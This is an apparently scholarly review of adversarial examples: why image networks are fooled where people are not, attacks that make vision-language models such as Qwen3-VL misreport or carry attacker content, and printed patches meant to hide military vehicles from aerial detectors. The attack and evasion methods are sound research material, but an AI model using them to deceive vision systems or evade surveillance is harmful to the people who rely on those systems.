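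Both findings can hold because they require different amounts of overlap between models and people. The 2023 result requires only that some changes that alter a robust model's answer also alter a person's. Reznik and colleagues searched for cases where models and people differ. Suppose two models each agree with people on 95 of 100 pictures and make their five mistakes on different ones. They disagree with each other on ten pictures, and each agrees with people on half of those. A search that keeps only the pictures on which the models disagree will make two good models look no better than chance.

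The two studies also made their pictures differently. Gaziv and colleagues kept theirs within a fixed distance of a real photograph, whereas Reznik and colleagues let an image generator produce any picture on which the models disagreed. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same answer when a real photograph changes slightly, but for pictures further from real photographs, it does not directly teach the network where the boundaries between categories should be. Consistent with this, among the 17 additional models that Reznik and colleagues tested, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often.

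The two groups also used different kinds of robust model. The later study used only models trained with a limit on the change to each value, which Gaziv and colleagues found less effective for steering people than models trained with a limit on the total length of the change. Running the disagreement test on the second kind would show how much this difference matters. Even those models matched people only partly in 2023, since people chose something other than the target 40% of the time.

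Reznik and colleagues add that people may have quirks that nobody has found, because an experimenter can't optimise a picture against one person's brain. Wei and colleagues came closer to this with their ambiguous handwritten digits. They tuned a separate network to each participant's answers, which improved its predictions for 241 of 246 people. They then used pairs of these networks to generate digits that two particular people should read differently, and the two people disagreed about these digits more often than about randomly chosen ones.

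## Why networks are misled where people are not

Adversarial training makes networks harder to mislead, but even the best robust models misread many pictures after changes that hardly affect people. Researchers have offered several explanations, most of which can be true together, but they lead to different expectations about whether better models will solve the problem.

### How fragile networks still are

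The table gives each model's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs before and after an attack with a budget of 4. Reznik and colleagues used the four robust models, and the ordinary network in the first row comes from Salvatore and colleagues.

| Network | Training | Correct on clean photographs | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | Adversarial | 71.0% | 42.2% |
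| ViT-B/16 | Adversarial | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 79.7% | 62.3% |

A budget of 4 lets an attacker change each pixel value by less than 2% of its range. People rarely misnamed single pictures even at a budget of 16, so an attack at 4 should barely lower their accuracy.

Most robust models do worse than the two at the bottom of the table. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Its 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean photographs and 46.7% under attack at the same budget. The newest models are from 2024, so later ones may do better. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8, the most robust entry got 75.3% right under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would get about 90% right in a similar test.

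Large models that answer questions about pictures are far more capable than these classifiers, but small changes can mislead them too. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, an openly available model whose gradient they could compute. The model divides a picture into blocks and turns each block into a list of numbers that its language component takes as input. To make the model identify a dog as a cat, for example, they altered the dog picture until each list resembled the list for the same block of a cat picture. They counted the attack as a success only if the model's answers named a cat as the main object, confirmed that the picture showed a cat and denied that it showed a dog.

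At a budget of 4, the attack met this standard for 38.2% of 469 pairs of pictures. For 80.6% of the pairs, the model at least confirmed that the target was there. In one successful case, the model described the cat as lying on the stone steps from the dog's picture. On short videos, the attack fully replaced the content 35.9% of the time at a budget of 1, the smallest change that an ordinary digital picture can record.

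These figures come from ideal conditions for an attacker. Each perturbation had to work on only one model and didn't have to survive compression or resizing. Attackers without access to the model need larger changes. With a perturbation budget of 16, the transfer attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-6.1 Sol, about as often as against GPT-6 Astra.

Disturbing a model's answer is also much easier than controlling it. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to plant chosen content in the answers of four open models, using patterns that each had to work on several photographs. At a budget of 16, the patterns noticeably changed 66.4% of 6,615 answers, but only 50 answers (0.76%) contained any trace of the attacker's content.

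### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the large number of inputs that a network adds together. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. A typical ImageNet input has *n* = 150,528 values. Suppose also that all the weights have the same size *w*, half of them positive and half negative.

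An attacker who knows the weights can raise every value with a positive weight by *ε* and lower every value with a negative weight by *ε*, so that every change pushes the score upwards. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of their effects cancel out:

$$\Delta s_{\text{aligned}}=n\,w\,\varepsilon,\qquad \Delta s_{\text{random}}\approx\sqrt{n}\,w\,\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{\Delta s_{\text{aligned}}}{\Delta s_{\text{random}}}\approx\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 388$$

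The aligned change moves the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same size. An aligned change of a tenth of a level therefore has as much effect as random noise of about 39 levels, which anyone would notice.

The calculation fits the early finding that random noise does little harm to networks. Handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 values, so the calculation predicts a ratio of 28 for them. Szegedy and colleagues found that calculated changes did more damage to a digit classifier than random noise about 16 times as large. That is fairly close, given that the calculation treats the network as a simple sum and a real network is more complicated.

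Daniely and Mehalel proved a similar result for convolutional networks with random weights. They show that the network's output is probably small, that its gradient is probably not small, and that the gradient hardly changes close to the picture. A single short step along the gradient therefore has at least a 95% probability of pushing the output past zero, which changes the network's answer. The total length of the step does not have to grow with the number of pixels, so in a large picture the change to each pixel value can be tiny.

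The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, and training could make them more or less sensitive. It also assumes a fixed number of layers and excludes ReLU, a very common component.

The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because robust models have as many inputs as ordinary ones, and a human eye has roughly a hundred million receptors. Salvatore and colleagues add that a linear account doesn't easily explain why attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one. In the simple model above, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step would work just as well.

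The linear calculation also leaves out how far apart the classes are. If the average cat and the average dog differed by 40 levels at every pixel value, in the direction of the weights, a change of 4 levels would cover only a tenth of the distance between them. Small changes can switch the network's classification from one to the other only if the network relies on much fainter differences.

### Patterns that predict the label

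Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks do rely on such faint differences, because they help to predict the label. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label on ordinary pictures but a small perturbation can reverse it. For two classes, with *y* equal to +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and *f*(*x*) measuring how strongly the pattern is present, this means

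$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

Suppose a fine pattern covers the whole picture and shifts every pixel value by 1 level, in one direction for cats and in the other for dogs. Pixel values might vary by 50 levels for other reasons, so nobody looking at the picture would see the pattern. But a network can add up all 150,528 values. If the other variation were independent from pixel to pixel, the total for an average cat would lie nearly 8 standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, so the network would almost never be wrong. An attacker could turn the average cat into the average dog by changing each value by only 2 levels. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so a real pattern would be less reliable, but the same reasoning applies.

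To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture slightly towards another class and gave it that class's label. A picture of a dog altered towards "cat" was labelled a cat, although people would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

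This explanation also accounts for transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs can learn the same patterns. It suggests that robust networks should be less accurate, because they ignore some useful patterns. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean photographs. The differences ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Some of the ordinary networks used older training recipes, so the true loss may be larger. But adversarial training is also a harder task for a network of a given size, which could lower accuracy even if the network doesn't give up any useful patterns.

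The patterns have some meaning for people, since Veerabadran and colleagues measured a slight influence. But people evidently give them very little weight compared with the object in plain view.

Some adversarial examples may not depend on such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't directly address attacks that neither add nor remove a non-robust feature. It also discusses a gap the theory has to explain: networks trained on "robust" datasets, which researchers build to remove these features, are still less robust than adversarially trained networks.

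*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network could be vulnerable even without misleading patterns in the data. Networks often represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Moving the network's internal state one unit towards one concept then also moves it half a unit away from each of the others. An attacker can therefore affect one concept by changing another. Stevinson and colleagues show in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, but this does not establish how much it contributes to the vulnerability of large image models.

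### Too many images count as cats

Salvatore and colleagues studied the whole set of images that a network would classify as a cat with over 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting with random noise and adjusting it along the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise to people.

To measure how many independent ways the sampled images vary, the researchers used the participation ratio:

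$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λ*ⱼ* is the variance of the images along direction *j*. If the images varied equally in 20 directions and in no others, the participation ratio *d* would be 20. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, and an ordinary network's set for a class had a participation ratio of about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of the class. A second method, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The paper's opening illustration compares the 3,060 from the first method with the 20 from the second, but the difference is very large by either method.

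Larger pictures gave the same result. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, the set for a string of random letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

A set that extends in nearly every direction should lie close to any picture, so an attacker needs only a small change to get there. The researchers work this out for a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions in a space of *D*. The expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

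$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\!\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2$$

where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Every direction that the set doesn't extend into adds a sixth to the squared distance. With *D* at 3,072, the first term falls from 509 when *d* is 20 to just 2 when *d* is 3,060. In the researchers' simulations, the whole squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50.

Even a squared distance of 50 is far more than an attacker normally needs, since a budget of 8 on a CIFAR-10 picture allows at most 3. The ellipsoid shows why size matters but not how such small attacks succeed. Measurements on real networks come closer to explaining this. The squared distance from random noise to the set was about 600 for the networks with the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter.

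If oversized sets make networks vulnerable, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 networks, none of which had been trained to shrink its sets. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, much closer to the 10 for photographs, and some images from their smallest sets looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had ratios of about 1,400 to 3,000, and its images looked like noise.

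Three features of the method make this evidence weaker than it looks:

- The samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and the participation ratio is bound to be high. The high dimension and the short distance are then largely the same finding.
- Robust models are less confident in general, at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks. A fixed threshold of 90% is therefore a much stricter test for robust models and may make their sets look smaller.
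- The figure for people comes from photographs, not from anyone's judgments. People also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and grainy pictures, so the set of images they would call cats must be larger than a collection of photographs.

The correlation also doesn't show whether smaller sets make a network robust or whether adversarial training produces both the smaller sets and the robustness. Researchers could test this by training networks to have smaller sets, without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attacking the networks.

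### Large changes that defeat people but not the network

If a network accepts too many images as cats, some of them should be images in which people can't see a cat. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made such images from photographs that both people and the network could recognise. Instead of limiting how much the picture could change, Borji required a minimum change and adjusted it so that the network kept its correct answer:

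$$\|x'-x\|_2\ge\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x')=y$$

Here *f*(*x*′) is the network's output for the altered picture and *y* is the correct label. The attack worked almost every time, and the network remained nearly 100% confident. Five people then looked at altered CIFAR-10 pictures and at others with the same amount of random noise. They could choose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell".

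| Length of the change | Typical change per value (0 to 255) | People correct, Borji's images | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 5 | 23 | 63% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 55 | 9% | 8% |
| 16 | 74 | 8% | 5% |

The network scored 100% on Borji's images at every length, but only because Borji kept the pictures that it still classified correctly. The study also has only 260 judgments in all, with between 12 and 23 for each level of alteration of Borji's images. That is enough to show that people can't recognise heavily altered pictures, but not to detect a modest difference between Borji's images and random noise.

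People did about as badly with noise as with these images, so there is no sign that the images exploit a special weakness in human vision. The images are badly distorted, and it is surprising that one network still classifies them correctly. Other networks often don't. At the second-largest change that Borji tested on CIFAR-10, a second network kept the correct label for half the images made on the first. When the images were made on the second network and tested on the first, the rate was 23%. On larger photographs it was about 10%, and it fell to almost nothing as the change grew. The attacked network therefore keeps the correct label mostly because of its own quirks.

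Adversarial training did not help against the attack, which succeeded every time against a network with 45% robust accuracy. This makes sense because adversarial training does not teach a network to give up its answer once a picture has become unrecognisable. The result also fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that a network with similar robustness still had very large sets.

### Differences in eyes, brains and experience

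People also differ from networks in how they see and learn, but researchers have tested only some of these differences as explanations for adversarial examples.

The retina smooths an image before the brain receives it. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated part of this process. They treated each pixel as a light-sensitive cell and let current flow between neighbouring cells, which evens out small differences. Under a strong attack, three networks got between 44% and 68% of pictures right when the images first passed through this filter, compared with about 10% when standard image clean-up methods were used.

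However, the benefit disappeared when Yue and colleagues let gradients pass through the filter during training. They suggest that the brain may benefit from sending no feedback to the retina. But the filter may mainly have prevented the attack from finding a useful gradient, in which case an attacker who modelled the filter could get around it. Elsayed and colleagues attacked networks through a retinal blur layer in this way. The simulation by Yue and colleagues involved no people or animals, so it can't establish that the retina protects anyone.

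Eye movements might protect people because a perturbation that works from one viewpoint may fail from another, but this is mostly conjecture. Attackers can design perturbations that still work after shifts and rotations, as Brown and colleagues did with the toaster sticker. People were also far harder to fool than networks in the 63-millisecond experiment, which left little time for eye movements or feedback in the brain. Neither can therefore account for most of the gap, although both may help people who look for longer.

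The evidence about shape and texture is more direct. Many networks, especially convolutional ones, classify objects largely by texture, while people rely more on outlines. A faint perturbation might change the texture of a cat's fur without changing the cat's outline, and so affect networks more than people. The preference Veerabadran and colleagues found for attention-based perturbations is only weak evidence for this idea.

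Borji's images provide a stricter test of whether networks differ from people because they rely on texture. At a length of 5, Borji's measure of surviving texture had dropped to zero, while the measure for edges was still 0.45, where 1 means unchanged. If reliance on texture explained the difference, an attention-based network, which should rely more on shape, should recognise these pictures better than a second convolutional network. Instead, it kept 8 to 11 percentage points less of its usual accuracy than the convolutional network did. A network trained only on edges also did badly.

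This result is evidence against shape as a complete explanation, but it comes from an unusual kind of image. Borji's attention-based network was also small, and its reliance on shape was assumed from earlier research. The network under attack kept its answer after the texture was gone and most of the edges had changed, so if it was using either, these measures could not detect it.

Finally, people learn from a moving world, while networks such as those in the table learn mostly from separate photographs. A child sees the same cat from many angles and in changing light, which might teach the visual system to ignore small changes. Testing this would require training otherwise identical networks, some on moving scenes and others on still pictures. Zhang and colleagues' successful attack on videos suggests that the ability to process video offers little protection by itself, but their experiment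 did not vary how the model learned.

### Whether better models will close the gap

If networks are vulnerable because they use faint but useful patterns, ordinary gains in accuracy should not close the gap with people. Training a network only to give correct answers rewards using these patterns, and a better network may learn more of them. The linear explanation gives no reason to expect improvement either, since more accurate networks have at least as many inputs. Qwen3-VL is consistent with both explanations, because it can hold a conversation about a picture but still misreport the picture's contents after a change of 4 levels.

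According to Salvatore and colleagues' explanation, the gap between people and networks should close only if training shrinks the sets of images that networks accept. Adversarial training has reduced the participation ratio from about 3,060 to about 250, but not to 10. The biological explanations give more reason for optimism, since they imply that a network could become robust by seeing or learning more like a person, without training on attacks. So far, the evidence for this is weak.

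Larger adversarially trained models do seem to be more robust. The two largest models that Reznik and colleagues used have over four times as many parameters as the smallest, and their robust accuracy is about 18 to 20 points higher, although their training also differed. But the same study found that a higher score does not necessarily bring a model closer to people's judgments. A model that withstands every change of 4 levels could also still fail against a printed patch.

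## Patches and painted patterns on real objects

Most of the attacks described so far change a digital image after the camera has recorded it. An attacker who can't access that image has to change the scene instead, by adding a printed or painted pattern. In edited aerial photographs, such patches have hidden most aircraft from a detector. Printed patches have hidden real cars from a drone 60 metres up, but they failed completely in a desert test from about twice that height. Researchers usually assume that people can see the patches, but hardly anyone has tested this.

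### What printing, distance and angle do to a pattern

A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8 can fool a network because thousands of these small changes align with what the network is sensitive to. A printed pattern loses that alignment as soon as the camera moves, because each pixel then records a slightly different part of the pattern. Printing, sunlight, shade and haze also change the pattern's colours.

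Distance removes detail as well. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a simple formula for this. If a patch has *R* small squares of colour along a side of *s* metres, and each image pixel covers *g* metres of ground, the number of squares that fall within the width of one pixel is

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Their patch had 256 squares along its 2-metre side. Each image pixel covered 5.6 cm, about the width of seven squares, and the sensor blends the squares within a pixel into one colour. However fine the design, the patch is only about 36 pixels wide in the image. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, it would be about 7 pixels wide.

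That leaves the attacker with coarse blocks of colour, far fewer than the pixels in a whole photograph. Each block therefore has to affect the network more, which favours large patches with strong contrasts, and people see these easily too.

The pattern must also work from many positions, so attackers optimise it over many simulated views at once, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster sticker. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues rotated their patches through a full circle during optimisation, because a parked plane can point in any direction. The finished patches consisted mostly of ring-like patterns, which look the same from every side.

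Shrestha's team measured how much this versatility weakens a patch. They tried to make a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, stop labelling vehicles as vehicles. A patch that they optimised for one image, with no limit on its colours, removed the vehicle label from 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area it covered. A patch that had to work on every vehicle removed the label from only 6.5% of them.

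In simulated drone images, the success rate of a printable patch fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. It was 28.9% when the camera looked almost straight down and zero when the view slanted by more than 60 degrees. The rate varied much less with the time of day, from 10.8% to 17.4%.

An attacker who doesn't know which model the enemy uses also can't be sure that a design will work. The same printable design succeeded 77.5% of the time against one segmentation network and 1.7% against another, though any object of that size would have produced part of the higher success rate. Against four detectors, the patches did hardly better than an unoptimised decal of the same size.

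Printers' limited colour range was a smaller obstacle. Shrestha and colleagues measured which colours their printer could reproduce and limited the patch to eight of them. For reasons they could not explain, this made the attack more successful against three of six ordinary segmentation networks and less successful against some other models.

Painting the whole vehicle gives the attacker more surface to work with, but involves a similar trade-off. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that unrestricted patterns were highly effective, while patterns that someone could realistically apply were less effective.

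### Aircraft patches in edited photographs

The best-known study on military aircraft is by Adhikari and colleagues, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They argued that large planes are hard to cover with a camouflage net, but a small patch might hide one from a detector. They pasted patches onto planes in aerial and satellite images and ran YOLOv2, a detector already a few years old, on 850 test images.

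They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the real objects and reports few false ones. Covering part of a plane with anything makes it harder to detect, so they also tested patches of random noise.

| Patch | Width and height, relative to the box around the plane | Average precision, random noise | Average precision, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
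| Small, on the plane | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the plane | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

With the large patch, the detector found no planes at a setting where one in five of its reports was false. But noise alone, at the same size, nearly halved its score. The small patch is better evidence that the attack works, because noise of that size lowered the score only slightly.

The researchers never printed a patch, but they expected a printed one to work about as well. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, doubted this, because the larger patches stuck out past the edges of the aircraft and nobody could have mounted them.

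### Printed patches outdoors

The first printed patches used against object detectors hid people. In 2019, researchers showed that a person holding a patterned piece of cardboard could avoid detection by YOLOv2, and others later printed a pattern on a sweater. These tests took place at close range. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the cardboard attack did not carry over well to YOLOv3, the next version of the detector.

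Du's team, at two universities in Adelaide, tested printed patches on real cars. They photographed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They optimised the patches on those photographs, with full knowledge of the target detector. One design was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, to lay on the ground around the car.

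In the examples shown, the detector normally scored the cars above 0.9. Their scores fell to 0.32 and 0.40 with a roof patch and to 0.29 with strips. The detector missed all three because its threshold was 0.5.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives a fuller set of results. It credits its table of outdoor results to Du's team, and the sites, heights and patch sizes match, so the table should not count as a second trial. Across 11 combinations of car, patch, light and movement, the average score with the patch was 0.20 to 0.75 times the average without it. If an unpatched car scores 0.9, this ratio must be below about 0.56 for the average score to drop below the threshold, as it was in nine of the 11 cases. In the other two, the detector would usually still have found the car. Even when the average is low, the detector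 may find the car again in some frames, which gives someone watching a video another chance to notice it.

Computer tests can be poor predictors of outdoor results. In Woo and Lee's digital test, strips on the ground lowered the detector's scores by 85.5% and a roof patch lowered them by 72.6%, but the roof patch did better on the real street. A likely reason is that the patch moves with the car, whereas the strips only work if the car stands in the right place.

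Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, where they call the patches "entirely ineffective". The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They shot 22 videos, some with printed patches in the scene, and ran four versions of Faster R-CNN, another common detector, on the footage.

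The Adelaide team rehearsed at the site of the attack and filmed from much lower than the RAND team. The RAND team made its patches from public collections of aerial and satellite images, then took them to a desert site with glare, dust and trees. None of its four detectors suited the site well, and it assessed some of the results by eye. The Adelaide result shows what a well-informed attacker can do in a familiar place, while the RAND result suggests that an attacker who has to improvise will struggle. However, nobody has varied the conditions one at a time to find out which made the difference.

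Neither of the two papers from 2026 adds an outdoor trial with a full-sized vehicle. Shrestha and colleagues printed their patch for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them indoors and on a driveway, at distances that imitated a drone's view. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched their simulated heights, the patch never hid the vehicle. This doesn't prove that it can't. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is

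$$(1-p)^{21},$$

which only falls to 5% when *p* reaches 13.3%. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, so the test was too small to contradict it.

The outdoor evidence therefore dates from 2021 and 2022 and covers detectors that were no longer new at the time. It can't show how well patches work against the models that armed forces use in 2026.

### Attempts at a less visible patch

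Adhikari and colleagues also tried to make a patch that people would find harder to spot. They added a penalty for colourfulness, using a formula that other researchers had developed from people's ratings of pictures:

$$M=S+0.3\,D$$

Both terms are calculated from two numbers for each pixel. The first is how far its red value exceeds its green value, and the second is how far the average of its red and green values exceeds its blue value. Both numbers are zero for any shade of grey. *S* is how widely these numbers vary across the patch, and *D* is how far their averages are from zero. The less colourful patch was much worse at hiding planes. The formula is also a poor guide to visibility, since a black-and-white chessboard has a colourfulness of zero but stands out on almost any aircraft.

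Wise and Plested used a better measure, a standard formula for how different two colours look, to compare the patch with the part of the photograph it covered. Their algorithm alternated between steps that made the patch more deceptive and steps that brought its colours closer to the original. They tested it on five photographs of planes, with a separate patch for each.

| Patch | Detector's mean average precision | Colour distance from the original |
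|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0 |
| Plain white | 68.6% | 5,313 |
| Plain black | 69.5% | 5,873 |
| Adversarial, no colour limit | 7.3% | 4,347 |
| Adversarial, colours kept closer | 6.7% | 2,855 |
| As above, with four colour steps per deceptive step (earlier trial) | 67.6% | 854 |

The paper calls the fifth patch "imperceptible", but no participants looked at any of the patches, so the description is based on the colour-distance formula and the researchers' impression. The patch's colour distance from the original was about a third smaller than that of the patch with no colour limit, and it fooled the detector just as well. That distance was still more than half that of a plain white square, which nobody would overlook. When the researchers reduced the distance to 854, the detector did almost as well as it had with the white square.

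The patches also had advantages that a painted aircraft would lack. Wise and Plested optimised and tested each patch on the same photograph, at a few rotations and brightness levels, and did not print any of them. A patch that matches a white fuselage in one photograph may stand out when the sun moves.

An attacker who needs to avoid human notice may have to alter the digital image instead of the object. In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf argued in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that an attack has to be imperceptible where human operators watch the images, and they described patches on objects as often clearly visible. Their attack laid a faint pattern over entire video frames of military vehicles, with a perturbation budget of 8. They optimised it on vehicles 1,500 metres away, and at other distances it typically cut the detector's mean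 average precision by more than 95%.

That is far more than any printed patch has achieved outdoors, but the attacker needs full knowledge of the detector and must get into the camera or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues chose the budget partly by looking at the pattern themselves. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study flagged 27.4% of pictures altered at the same budget, so the designers' own inspection can't establish that operators would miss the pattern.

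### Finding the patch by machine

Adam Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, asked whether patches might be easier to find than the things they hide. For *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Van Etten pasted ten patches from earlier studies, including the TNO ones, into satellite images and trained a detector to find them. The detector was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.999. (F1 combines the share of patches that the detector finds with the share of its reports that are right, and its maximum is 1.) *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten's blog post about this test, concluded that patches this easy to find are not much of a worry.

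That detector had trained on the same ten designs, so Van Etten ran a harder test with 24 new patches, some partly transparent, and drone images of cars, vans, trucks and buses. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to an average of 0.38. A patch detector trained on ten of the new designs scored 0.68 on average across all 24. The paper's claim that the patches were 24% more detectable than the vehicles comes from comparing 0.68 with 0.55. This comparison is a little unfair to the vehicle detector, which also had to distinguish between types of vehicle.

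Patch detectors work less well on designs they weren't trained on. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches that were not among its ten training designs. One of these was also the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, lowering the vehicle detector's score to 0.25, which conflicts with the TNO finding that a patch needs bright colours to work well. Van Etten suspects that the two patches escaped detection because they lacked colour. But the patch detector scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on six other designs that the paper labels grey, so colour can't be the whole explanation.

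An attacker can therefore look for a design that the defender's patch detector has never seen, which the defender can add to the training set once someone notices it. Van Etten tested the patch detector on images that contained patches, so the results give little indication of how often it would raise false alarms over thousands of ordinary images.

Both tests used only digital patches and a machine to detect them. A tired analyst may still miss a patch that a detector finds easily, and the two black-and-white patches might be obvious to anyone.

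### Who has looked at the patches

None of these studies tested whether people notice the patches or recognise what they are attached to.

| Study | Form of the attack | Basis for judging whether people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Adhikari and colleagues | Digital patches on planes | A colourfulness formula |
| Du and colleagues | Printed patches on and around cars | None; the trial measured detector scores |
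| Hartnett and colleagues | Printed patches in the desert | None; the trial assessed detector output |
| Wise and Plested | Digital patches on planes | A colour-difference formula |
| Van Etten | Digital patches on vehicles | A second detector |
| Van Lier and colleagues | Faint pattern over the whole frame | The researchers' own inspection |
| Woo and Lee | Digital patches on and around cars | The researchers' impression of how unnatural they looked |
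| Shrestha and colleagues | Simulated patches, and printed ones on model vehicles | None; the limits concerned printing and design |

The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Firestone, whose participants often guessed the machine's mistake from a noisy patch that covered 2% of a photograph. But the participants saw single photographs and knew that the machine had given a surprising answer for each one, whereas an analyst scans large images for objects that may not be there.

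Researchers could easily run the missing experiment by showing image analysts aerial photographs at several resolutions, some with a patched aircraft, some with an ordinary aircraft and some with no aircraft. They would ask the analysts what they see and whether anything looks suspicious, and count false alarms as well as hits. Until someone does this, calling patches "conspicuous" is a reasonable guess mainly for large, bright patches in sharp images.

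### Two meanings of "conspicuous"

When researchers call a patch conspicuous, they may mean that it fails to hide the aircraft from a person. Someone reviewing the image recognises a plane by its wings, tail and fuselage, and a coloured square on one wing leaves all of these in view. Patterns on the ground beside the target, such as those in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), do not cover the target at all.

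The patch may also give away the attempt to hide something. Coloured rings on a fighter are painted there deliberately, so a reviewer who knows about adversarial patches can tell that an enemy is trying to deceive the detector. The reviewer then has a reason to search the rest of the airfield by eye, including the places where the detector found nothing.

A reviewer can have one of these advantages without the other. In a satellite image with 30 cm pixels, a fighter 15 metres long is 50 pixels long, which is enough for a trained person to recognise it. A patch a tenth as long is 5 pixels across and could pass for a hatch, a tool cart or a shadow. The 20 cm strips from the Adelaide trial would be narrower than a pixel. The reviewer would still see the fighter but have no reason to suspect an attack. The low resolution also limits the attacker, who has only 25 blocks of colour to work with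 in a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. None of these trials tested a printed patch from orbit. In a coarser image, the reviewer might recognise neither the patch nor the aircraft.

When a pattern passes for ordinary paint, a person can recognize the object but miss the attack, even in a sharp image. Shrestha and colleagues mention an aerial patch that other researchers designed to look like rust, and Wise and Plested suggest adding standard aircraft markings to a patch. Neither would stop a person from seeing the aircraft. But a reviewer who finds a rusty truck that the detector missed will probably assume it made an ordinary error, correct it and go on trusting the detector. In the next image, the same pattern could hide another truck from the detector, and the reviewer wouldn't think to look for it.

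A patch meant to fool a detector can also undermine camouflage meant to fool people. If soldiers hide a vehicle under a net and lay a bright patch on top, the net may hide the vehicle from a person and the patch may fool the detector, but the patch also draws the person's eye to the net. An attacker who wants to deceive both needs a single design that works on people and machines together.

A reviewer looking for patches may flag harmless things that look like them, such as advertisements on roofs or coloured tarpaulins over vehicles. If real patches are rare, most of the reviewer's alarms will be false, as with faintly altered photographs.

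Both advantages also require the reviewer to see the image. Adhikari and colleagues point out that an operator who receives only the detector's findings never sees a plane that the detector missed.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

In the most widely told story about evading a military detector, US Marines fooled it without a printed pattern. Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on the account of Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

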